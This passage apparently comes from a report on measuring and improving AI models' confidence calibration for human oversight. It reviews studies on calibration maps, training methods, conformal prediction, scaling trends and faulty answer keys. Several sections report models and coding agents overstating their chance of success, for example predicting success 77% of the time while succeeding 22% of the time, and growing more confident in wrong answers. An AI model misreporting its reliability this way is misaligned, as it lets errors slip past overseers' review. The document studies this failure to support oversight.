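GSMHard contains problems like those in GSM8K but with much larger numbers, so the two sets differ more in difficulty than in subject. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, used both sets to test functions that convert the average probability of an answer's tokens into a probability that the answer is right. Llama 3.1 8B solved 82% of the GSM8K test problems and 35% of the GSMHard ones, while Qwen3-4B solved 94% and 70%. The table gives calibration error.

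| Model, and the set on which the map is used | No map | Isotonic map from the other set | Temperature from the other set | Isotonic map from the same set | Temperature from the same set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 | 0.064 | 0.091 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 | 0.077 | 0.131 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.056 | 0.080 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 | 0.019 | 0.044 |

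Calibration maps fitted on GSM8K improved calibration on GSMHard, because the raw confidence scores were too high on both sets and the maps lowered them. But the improvement was only 15% to 37% of what the same kind of map achieved when fitted on GSMHard itself. With the isotonic map from GSM8K, Llama's average confidence on GSMHard could still have been as high as 76%, more than twice its accuracy. Three of the four maps fitted on GSMHard made calibration on GSM8K worse.

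The map from raw to calibrated confidence also has to be refitted for each new model. When Ma and colleagues took the isotonic map fitted to Qwen's answers on GSM8K and applied it to Llama's answers to the same problems, Llama's calibration error rose from 0.166 to 0.624. An overseer who upgrades the model but keeps the old map could therefore get less accurate confidence estimates than with no map.

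Refitting takes few marked examples if someone can mark the hard answers. Fifty were enough for a large improvement, and GSMHard required fewer than the easier sets. When a model is nearly always right, a small sample contains few confident mistakes to learn from, whereas a random sample of hard problems contains plenty.

Even methods that seem to need no map can depend on hard examples. Ma and colleagues tested one that randomly switches off parts of the network several times and measures how much the model's prediction of its answer changes. Without a map, this gave Llama a calibration error of only 0.152 on GSMHard. But they had used 100 marked problems from each set to choose how much of the network to switch off, and they chose 20% for GSMHard. Someone with only GSM8K answers would have had no reason to choose that rate, because 10% suited GSM8K. On the 100 GSMHard problems, the error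 was 0.308 at 10% and 0.141 at 20%.

### Training a model to state better confidence

A model that learns to state its confidence could in principle do better than a map, since it can use everything it detects in a question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested this by training Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics problems. It also proposes CalibSFT, an extra training stage before RLCR. The table shows some of the study's 16 test sets.

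| Test | RLCR: accuracy | RLCR: calibration error | RLCR: AUROC | With CalibSFT: calibration error | With CalibSFT: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91% | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| AIME 2026 (school competition) | 48% | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| MinervaMath | 52% | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| LiveBench (reasoning puzzles) | 32% | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| NQOpen (factual questions) | 23% | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.72 |

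After RLCR training, the model was slightly underconfident on MATH-500, but its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 23 percentage points on MinervaMath, 29 on LiveBench and 52 on NQOpen. Accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, while average confidence was less than 10 points lower. The gap was largest on NQOpen's factual questions, which don't require harder reasoning than the training problems but do require knowledge that a small model often lacks.

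Confidence separated correct from incorrect answers best on AIME, the hardest mathematics in the table, with an AUROC of 0.94. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, and the model attempted each one 32 times, so the result mostly shows that the model was more confident on problems it usually solved than on those it usually failed.

The study traces the overconfidence to habits that the model has before RLCR begins. In its original state, fewer than 5% of its responses had a confidence below 0.5, and reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. If the model states confidence value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the training signal for that value is

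$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the logit that controls how often the value appears, $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating it and $J$ is the average reward. The signal for a rare value is weak however good the value would be. With a 5% chance of a low value and eight attempts per question, about two-thirds of questions produce no low value at all.

CalibSFT tries to break this habit first. The original model answers each training question 50 times, and each response $i$ gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate $q$ and the result of that response:

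$$c_i^* = \tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}y_i$$

If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, its right answers get a confidence target of 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.1. The developer selects training examples so that every target value appears equally often. The model learns confidence from all of these examples but reasoning only from the right answers.

Over eight test sets outside mathematics, adding CalibSFT lowered RLCR's average calibration error from 0.31 to 0.18 and raised its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.71. The gain is uneven, and the error on NQOpen is still 0.31, which is too large for a review threshold. On LiveBench, about half of the drop in calibration error comes from a rise in accuracy from 32% to 42%. The method also needs reinforcement learning, because CalibSFT alone reduced the original model's AUROC outside mathematics from 0.66 to 0.61.

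Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that a single confidence value mixes two judgments. Their method has the model state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. Training compares the first with the model's success rate over several attempts at the question, and the second with whether that particular answer was right. They trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics alone. The table compares the second confidence value with their own version of RLCR, giving calibration error and, in brackets, AUROC.

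| Test | 7B, RLCR | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, RLCR | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 0.092 (0.75) | 0.028 (0.81) | 0.029 (0.81) | 0.022 (0.80) |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.149 (0.60) | 0.093 (0.59) | 0.130 (0.62) | 0.025 (0.73) |
| TriviaQA | 0.161 (0.81) | 0.082 (0.81) | 0.144 (0.81) | 0.111 (0.86) |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.546 (0.66) | 0.296 (0.67) | 0.437 (0.67) | 0.399 (0.67) |

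CALIBER lowered calibration error in every comparison, but on unfamiliar tasks it hardly changed how well the smaller model's confidence ranked its answers. An overseer who releases answers above a fixed confidence threshold would release fewer errors with CALIBER than with RLCR, while one with a fixed review budget would see little difference. On GPQA and TriviaQA, a simpler method ranked answers slightly better than CALIBER at both model sizes. It has the model state one confidence after its answer and trains that confidence on the success rate. On SimpleQA, the larger CALIBER model got only 5% of the questions right, but its average confidence could have been as high as 45%.

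A result from Finlay and colleagues suggests why stating two values might help with unfamiliar questions. When they swapped the two training targets, the smaller model stayed about as well calibrated on mathematics, but both models' calibration error rose on all three unfamiliar tests. The smaller model's error on SimpleQA rose from 0.296 to 0.529. The researchers suggest that the first estimate learns to respond to signs of difficulty in the question itself, though they haven't tested this directly.

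### A calibrator for AI agents

Agents work through many steps and use tools such as web search, so they leave a longer record for a calibrator to use. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) summarises an agent's token probabilities in 48 features, which describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, how the first and last steps look and how long the work took. A simple formula (logistic regression) turns these features into a probability of success.

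A general calibrator trained on seven sets of tasks had a calibration error of 0.118 on GAIA, a set of difficult tasks for AI assistants that was kept out of its training. The token probabilities of the agent's last step had an error of 0.382. A calibrator trained on GAIA itself also had a higher error than the general one, at 0.142, perhaps because GAIA alone provides few examples. However, it ranked results better, with an AUROC of 0.686 against the general calibrator's 0.647.

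The general calibrator was trained on some very hard questions, since its seven training sets included GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The same paper's tests with a single training set are better evidence of how well calibrators carry over to harder questions. The table compares a calibrator trained on one set and applied to another with a calibrator trained on the second set. Both calibrators select a small number of features.

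| Trained on → used on | Calibration error | Calibration error if trained directly | AUROC | AUROC if trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro → StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro → MATH-500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro → Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

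The calibrator performed just as well when transferred between similar factual tasks. When it was transferred from MMLU-Pro's exam questions to Humanity's Last Exam, its calibration error was sixteen times that of direct training on the exam, but its AUROC was the same. This is much like the invented example with a score of 0.9, where accuracy changed but the ranking didn't. Direct training reduced the error to 0.031 mainly by lowering confidence overall. With an AUROC of 0.64, the confidence scores are a weak guide to which answers need review. When the calibrator was transferred from SimpleQA to GPQA, both its calibration and its ranking of answers got worse.

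### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction takes a different approach: it accepts the score as it is and attaches a guarantee to a set of answers. It works even with a badly calibrated score. For each of $n$ marked questions, the developer calculates how little probability the model gave to the right answer:

$$s_i = 1 - P_{\text{model}}(\text{right answer}_i)$$

To keep the right answer in the set 90% of the time, the developer sorts these values from lowest to highest and uses the one at position $\lceil 0.9(n+1) \rceil$ as a cutoff. For a new question, the system calculates the same value for every possible answer and keeps the answers whose values are at or below the cutoff. If one answer remains, the overseer can release it, but if several remain, the question goes to a person.

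With 99 marked questions, the cutoff is the 90th value. If the new question comes from the same source, the value for its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. This argument assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the new question could have been any of the hundred.

The guarantee holds on average over all questions and doesn't apply separately to the ones that nobody reviews. If half of the questions leave a single answer, 15% of those answers could be wrong as long as only 5% of the other sets lack the right answer. On open problems, the system can also keep only answers it has generated. If none of a model's proof attempts is correct, no cutoff will put a correct one in the set.

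Related methods control the error rate among the released answers, which is closer to what an overseer wants. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* used one of these methods. It calculated an upper limit on the error rate at each of 101 confidence thresholds, with a 95% probability that all the limits held together, and chose the lowest threshold whose limit met the target. On mathematics, with at most 10% errors allowed, RLCR could release 31% of its answers, or 63% after CalibSFT. Outside mathematics, even with 20% errors allowed, none of the five reinforcement learning methods could release any answers without CalibSFT. With it, they could release 17% to 23%, while a perfect ranking would have allowed about 55%. In both cases, the marked answers used to set the threshold came from the same test sets as the released ones. A threshold set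 on the mathematics questions would not have guaranteed the error rate on the others.

Harder questions are not exchangeable with the easier ones used to set the cutoff. The model tends to give their right answers less probability, so the scores of those answers, which rise as probability falls, cluster at the top of the ranking. If only 60% of these scores fall below the cutoff, the prediction set contains the right answer 60% of the time, and the procedure does not detect that the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

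Reweighting can repair this if the new questions are a different mixture of the kinds of question in the marked set. Each marked question $x$ gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{marked}}(x)}$$

which is the frequency of such questions in the new data divided by their frequency in the marked data. The cutoff then rises until the marked questions below it hold 90% of the total weight, counting the new question's own weight in the total. Suppose the marked set has 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, and the new data are half easy and half hard. Each easy question then gets a weight of 0.56 and each hard one a weight of 5. The ten hard questions now carry half of the weight, so the 100 questions give about as precise a cutoff as 36 equally weighted ones.

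If all the new questions are hard, only the marked questions that are hard count, and there must be at least nine of them for a 90% guarantee or 99 for a 99% guarantee. With fewer, the cutoff becomes infinite and every possible answer stays in the set, so every question goes to review. Reweighting cannot work if no marked question is as hard as the new ones.

Reweighting also assumes that questions that look alike are equally likely to be answered correctly in either set. The earlier example violates this assumption if the developer describes each question only by the model's score, because answers scored 0.9 were right 95% of the time in one set and 60% in the other. The weights have to use some visible sign of difficulty, such as the subject or the number of steps, but a proof with a subtle trap may show no such sign.

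### Tests from easy problems to much harder ones

The move from MMLU-Pro to Humanity's Last Exam is the largest jump in difficulty among these tests, but it doesn't isolate difficulty, because the exam's organisers selected questions that earlier models had failed. The move from GSM8K to GSMHard isolates difficulty better, but both consist of school-level problems, and the transfer test covered only two small models. AIME is harder than most school mathematics, but it counts as part of the training distribution in the study that used it. The CALIBER tests move from mathematics to science and trivia, which changes the subject along with the difficulty.

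None of these studies fitted a method on problems that people can easily check and then tested it on research-level problems in the same field. Researchers could come closer to this test with a large set of problems that specialists have rated for difficulty. They would fit each method on the lower difficulty levels, then report calibration error and AUROC on the highest. They would use the answers to the highest-level problems only for scoring.

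Until someone runs such a test, the best available fix depends on what has changed. Training on many kinds of task helps with new subjects, and reweighting helps when hard questions become more common but were already present in the marked set. For questions harder than anything in the fitting data, the evidence favours having experts mark a sample of about fifty and using it to refit the map from confidence to probability. If they can't mark that many, an overseer should expect the fitted probabilities to be too high and review a fixed share of answers, starting with the least confident, instead of relying on a threshold. How well this works depends on how well confidence ranks the answers, and that ranking weakened in some of these tests when the data changed, though not in all.

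## How calibration and error discrimination change as models become more capable

These problems might shrink as models become more capable, and early results were encouraging. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. They measured a model's confidence in each option as the probability it gave to that option's letter. Calibration improved with size in almost all cases. The largest model was well calibrated even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that language models found difficult.

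The result depended on the format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the largest model chose that option less often than it should have.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Those models had only been pre-trained, which means they had learned to predict the next token of existing text. Developers then use post-training to turn the model into a useful assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The pre-trained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but post-training made its calibration much worse. The two versions were equally accurate on average across the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried.

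The two kinds of training reward different things. Suppose a question has two options and the model's knowledge supports option A with probability $p = 0.7$. If the model gives A a token probability of $c$, its average penalty in pre-training is

$$-p\ln c-(1-p)\ln(1-c)$$

which is smallest when $c = p$. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only right answers. A model that picks A with probability $c$ is right with probability

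$$pc+(1-p)(1-c)$$

The expected reward is 0.58 at $c = 0.7$ and rises to 0.70 at $c = 1$. The reward therefore pushes the token probability towards 1, although A is right only 70% of the time.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes this argument for several common reinforcement learning methods and for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. An experiment in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) is consistent with this argument. The pre-trained Mistral 7B model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO.

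The same study looked at how a model's answers divide between different meanings, and found that pre-trained models with a billion parameters or fewer were already well calibrated. So some of the improvement with size that Kadavath and colleagues saw earlier may have come from larger models handling lettered answer options better.

Developers can restore at least some of the lost calibration. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed the calibration of their post-trained models on three tests by using a single temperature of 2.5. In *Know When You're Wrong*, a further round of training on example answers restored Qwen3-4B's calibration on seven tests.

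### Fixed tests and tasks at the edge of ability

Post-trained models can still look better calibrated from one generation to the next. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Among answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right. Among similarly confident answers from GPT-3.5, only 55% were right.

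That is a fixed test, because both models answered the same questions. It suits a company that uses each new model to process the same kind of invoice. A research group that gives each new model the problems its predecessor couldn't solve needs to know instead how well the model's confidence predicts whether its answers are correct on tasks it solves about half the time.

Results on a fixed test can improve while results at the edge stay the same. Suppose every generation of a model sets its confidence by the same formula, where $p$ is that model's own chance of being right:

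$$c = 0.6 + 0.4p$$

Overconfidence is then $c - p = 0.6(1-p)$, so it shrinks as the model gets better at a question.

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the fixed test | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Overconfidence on the fixed test | 30 points | 12 points | 3 points |
| Overconfidence on tasks the model solves half the time | 30 points | 30 points | 30 points |

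The third model looks ten times better on the fixed test, but when tasks are as hard for it as that test was for the first model, it is exactly as overconfident as the first model was.

Small models show an extreme version of this. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task. Calibration error fell with model size only because accuracy rose towards that range. Accuracy affects calibration error on the Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard in the same way.

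Larger models can get better Brier scores by answering more questions correctly, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration or error discrimination. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the larger model in each family always had the better score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, the worst result in the study, even though it was among Google's newest models. Xia and colleagues measured how well confidence holds up when the wording changes. They found that it improved only mildly with parameter count, and that the improvement often differed between models and methods.

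Error discrimination at the edge of a model's ability could even get worse as models improve, because a better model's mistakes may be harder to spot. When Kadavath and colleagues had models judge whether sampled answers were true, answers from smaller models were easier to classify, whatever the size of the judge. But larger models were also better at judging their own answers. Keeping only the answers a model thought more likely true than false raised its accuracy, and the gain was greater for larger models. A fixed test can't show which effect is stronger at the edge of ability.

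The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that tests meant to stay hard for years become too easy within months. A fixed test can therefore start at the limit of models' ability and soon be well within it.

### Predicting success before starting a task

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether more capable models are better at predicting their own success. In the first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The models attempted the tasks under a separate prompt.

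Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, though most did better than chance at assigning higher confidence to the tasks they solved. Within the Llama and GPT families, neither overconfidence nor AUROC showed a trend with general capability. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as capability increased and AUROC appeared to rise, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

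On a fixed test like this one, rising accuracy tends to reduce overconfidence by itself, which makes the lack of a trend in two of the three families more surprising. Claude's rising AUROC is also better evidence of improved self-knowledge than its falling overconfidence, because higher accuracy doesn't automatically raise AUROC.

The second experiment put money at stake. A model received nine offers of work in a row, each to write one Python function, and could accept or decline. Correct code earned $1 and incorrect code cost $1. The model could see all its earlier decisions and results. Barkan and colleagues ran 512 such sequences and arranged them so that each model could solve half of the tasks. If a model accepts a share $h$ of the tasks it can solve and a share $f$ of those it can't, its average profit per offer is

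$$\tfrac{1}{2}h-\tfrac{1}{2}f$$

A model earns nothing if it accepts every task, and 50 cents if it accepts all the solvable tasks and no others. If it accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the others, it earns 20 cents.

Some models learned from their failures. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made roughly no profit. All the models remained overconfident, still predicting success more than half the time after failing at half of the tasks in their record. The models that earned more did so mainly by declining more contracts, while their AUROC rose only slightly. An overseer can get a similar benefit by raising the review threshold.

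More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Each model accepted work fairly consistently when its stated confidence was above a certain level, so the bad decisions came from overconfidence.

Since every model could solve half of the tasks, differences in accuracy can't explain these results. This experiment tests models closer to the limit of their ability than the first one did, but not quite at it. All the original models had solved the solvable tasks and none had solved the unsolvable ones, so a model could tell them apart with only a general sense of which programming tasks are hard. At its real limit, a model would have to distinguish tasks it barely solves from tasks it barely fails. Barkan and colleagues also had to switch off reasoning in both experiments, because a reasoning model could have solved the task in its reasoning before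 giving its estimate.

### How confidence changes while an agent works

In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. They could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and stated their chance of eventual success after each one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident.

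The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first during a run, then fell below its starting value. Their confidence first grew quickly on the repairs they would complete, which widened the gap between these and the repairs they would fail. Confidence in the failing repairs then rose slowly, and the gap narrowed. For several of the models, AUROC recovered when they were asked to reflect on the finished work. An overseer may therefore get the least informative confidence estimates from such a model by asking late in a run but before it submits.

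Reasoning models did no better than the others. GPT-5.1 was tested both with and without reasoning, and its AUROC rose as it worked when reasoning was off, but not when it reasoned at medium effort.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) also studied coding agents in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, and found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates from a standard review of the finished result, although the differences weren't always statistically significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration. Finished work may look convincing to the model that produced it, much as models are more confident in an answer presented as their own.

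Some newer models grow less confident as they work. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) studied eight recent models controlling agents that act in an environment. The models first predicted almost complete success, then lowered their forecasts towards the true result, though all eight remained overconfident. The type of task may explain the difference from the Sonnet models. An agent acting in an environment can check which requirements it has met, while an agent repairing software may not know which tests will be run on its code.

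*Last Step Matters* (2026) found that uncertainty measured midway through long research tasks was of limited use for predicting failure. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their uncertainty about the first may have had little bearing on the final answer.

Such results are easy to misread if researchers pool estimates from every stage of the work. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that a pooled score reflects task difficulty and the agent's progress as well as its foresight. Barkan and colleagues calculated AUROC separately at each step, which controls for progress but not for task difficulty.

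### Whether self-knowledge carries over between domains

A model that is less confident in its weak subjects could apply the same caution to a new task that requires one of them without naming it. Wang (2026) tested for this ability in *MIRROR*, a study of 16 models from eight developers. Wang first measured each model's accuracy in eight domains, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social reasoning. Eleven of the models then attempted about 150 such tasks, each requiring a skill from one of these domains. Wang measured how strongly a model's accuracy in the unnamed domain correlated with signs of its confidence, such as how much it bet on its answer or whether it asked for help.

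The average correlations ranged from 0.019 to 0.175. Even these low figures may overstate the link, because the measure ignores whether a correlation is positive or negative. With 150 tasks, the measure would average about 0.065 even if there were no relationship.

Models were also overconfident on tasks that combined two domains. On 112 such tasks, every model's average stated confidence was above 73%, but its accuracy was below 54%. The models may not account for having two chances to fail, just as their confidence may not fall enough when a calculation gets longer. Hard tasks often combine skills from different domains.

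Wang then told the models how well they had scored in each domain. Before that, the models had gone ahead alone and failed on 60% of the task components in their weak domains. Seeing the scores did not lower that rate, but adding instructions on how to use them lowered it to 51%. An outside system that enforced limits based on the scores lowered it to 14%, but this reveals little about the models' self-knowledge, because the system made the decision for them.

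The paper also concludes that larger models are no better at identifying their limits, but its evidence for this is weak. Its main measure, the "MIRROR gap", compares a model's accuracy under two prompts, one of which requires a bet, and doesn't use confidence. The text reports that accuracy rises with size in the Llama 3.1 family while the gap stays flat, but the results table lists accuracy of 39%, 41% and 39% for the models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

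### Whether longer reasoning improves or inflates confidence

In LifeEval, reasoning models adjusted their confidence to task difficulty much better than chat models did. Users can often choose how long such a model reasons, but studies disagree about whether longer reasoning makes its confidence more accurate.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models became better calibrated as their reasoning progressed, and that their advantage over similar models without reasoning grew with model size. Forcing them to reason for longer did not reliably help. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, and was about the same at high effort (0.121).

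*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) studied problems with several solutions, where a model can be wrongly sure that it has found them all. Models were less confident when they reasoned for longer. Difficulty could explain part of that link, since models tend to reason for longer on harder problems, but overconfidence also fell when the models spent more time reflecting.

Other studies found instead that more reasoning can worsen calibration. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B's confidence appeared to grow faster than its accuracy beyond a certain amount of reasoning. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models answered wrongly at every reasoning setting. From the low to the high setting, calibration error on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Since accuracy was zero at both settings, the models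 had become more confident in their wrong answers.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports a larger effect, but the model was judging the strength of scientific evidence rather than its own answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated how confident experts were in statements from reports on climate change. Its average estimate was 6 points too high with no reasoning and 21 points too high with 384 tokens of reasoning.

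Most of these findings can be true together. Consider a made-up set of 100 questions:

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 80 |
| Confidence in right answers | 75% | 90% |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 65% | 85% |
| Overconfidence | 20 points | 9 points |
| Wrong answers released at a threshold of 80% | 0 | 20 |

Longer reasoning fixes 30 errors and more than halves overconfidence, but it also makes the model more confident in the 20 errors that remain. Before the change, every answer fell below the overseer's confidence threshold and was reviewed. If the overseer keeps the same threshold, no answer falls below it now, so all 20 errors get through without review.

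### Evidence from the newest models

Recent models respond better to a well-designed confidence prompt. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a new prompt on models that judged whether a text was faithful to its source. The prompt improved calibration in almost all of them. It also made the older models' judgments worse, but not those of flagship models released after 2025.

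The broadest public record for current models concerns abstention, which is a crude form of confidence: the model either answers or says that it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for the best models of the time. Under the scoring that Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company behind it, published at the launch, a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and an abstention earns nothing. A model with probability $p$ of being right can therefore expect

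$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

from answering, so it should answer only if $p$ is above 50%. The published net score is the average multiplied by 100.

At launch in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Scores have risen a great deal since. The table shows the most accurate model in each of three Artificial Analysis rankings from 2026. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy and net score.

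| Model | Question set | Right | Net score | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | original | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | original | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

Net score rises with accuracy even if a model never abstains. The last column, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calls the hallucination rate, avoids this problem because a model that always answers stays near 100% however much it knows. The fall from 86% to 57% suggests that the leading models have become more willing to admit when they don't know an answer, although the models come from two developers and the question set changed. But if an overseer sent only Claude Fable 5.2's abstentions to an expert, the expert would still not see 12 of every 21 questions that the model failed to answer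 correctly.

A low hallucination rate doesn't prove good error discrimination either, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates on the new set, at 4%, but a small model, LFM3-1.7B, comes next at 8%. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for another small model, MiniCPM5-1B. The most accurate model also doesn't necessarily have the lowest hallucination rate. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Claude Fable 5, that model ranked first for accuracy but fifteenth for avoiding hallucinations.

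A new model version may answer more questions without getting better at judging which ones it can answer correctly. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower. If the two models' other answers were equally good, slightly more than half of the extra answers must have been wrong.

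The original AA-Omniscience questions were at the edge of models' ability when the test began, but they stayed the same as models improved. For v1.1, released in October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. That moved the test back towards the edge, but Claude Fable 5.2 still answered 79% of it correctly. To keep a test at the edge for every model, evaluators would have to give each model questions hard enough that it answers about half of them correctly. They would then compare how well each model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

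## Measuring calibration when evaluators cannot check the answers

Testing calibration at the edge of a model's ability requires an answer key, because calibration compares confidence with correctness. But keys become less reliable as questions get harder. The answer to a school mathematics problem is easy to check. When only a few specialists understand a question, the key may be wrong, and an open research problem has no key. Evaluators who lack a reliable key must correct for errors in the key, wait until the answer becomes known, or find a substitute for correctness.

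### How a faulty answer key distorts the results

A model that gives 95% confidence to every answer and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But if 10% of the answer key is wrong, graders will mark the model's correct answers to those questions as errors. Its measured accuracy will then be 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, and it will look overconfident by 9.5 points.

Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy and $\varepsilon$ the share of questions for which the answer key is wrong. If the key's errors are spread at random across questions and the model never gives the key's wrong answer, its measured accuracy is $a(1-\varepsilon)$. A calibrated model therefore appears overconfident by $a\varepsilon$, and this gap grows as the model becomes more accurate.

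AUROC can suffer more, because the answers marked wrong now include correct ones, many of them with high confidence. If $u$ is the share of "wrong" answers that are really correct, and $A$ is the true AUROC, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-u)A + \tfrac{1}{2}u, \qquad u = \frac{a\varepsilon}{a\varepsilon + 1 - a}$$

The second term accounts for pairs in which both answers are correct, where confidence can do no better than chance. The table assumes an answer key that is 10% wrong, a model whose average confidence equals its accuracy, and a true AUROC of 0.90.

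| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Apparent overconfidence | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 2 points | 0.89 |
| 50% | 45% | 5 points | 0.86 |
| 80% | 72% | 8 points | 0.79 |
| 95% | 85.5% | 9.5 points | 0.64 |

In the last row, about two-thirds of the answers marked wrong are right, so a good confidence score looks like a poor one.

An evaluator can estimate $\varepsilon$ by having experts audit a random sample of the key, then recover the true accuracy, since 0.855/0.90 = 0.95. This correction works less well for an overseer who wants at most 1% errors among released answers. With a key that is 10% wrong, even flawless answers would appear to have a 10% error rate, and a small error in the estimate of $\varepsilon$ would be larger than the 1% limit.

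Errors in the answer key are also unlikely to be random if the test makers kept only questions that models failed. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and a model can answer 80% of all the questions correctly. It fails 190 of the 950 questions with a correct key. It also appears to fail the other 50, because its right answers don't match the key. The test makers keep these 240 questions, and 21% of them have a wrong key, compared with 5% of the submissions.

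### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam went through this kind of selection. In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI to compare the exam's biology and chemistry answers with published literature. It found about 29% to be incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. The organisers later ran their own check and put the figure at 18%.

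In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) then audited all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the other 689, often because experts disagreed or the question left out an assumption. Many of the revisions changed only the answer's explanation, which is not used in scoring. The researchers also gave several models the original and revised versions of the exam's text-only questions. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer had changed.

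| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Calibration error, all questions | Accuracy, revised questions | Calibration error, revised questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
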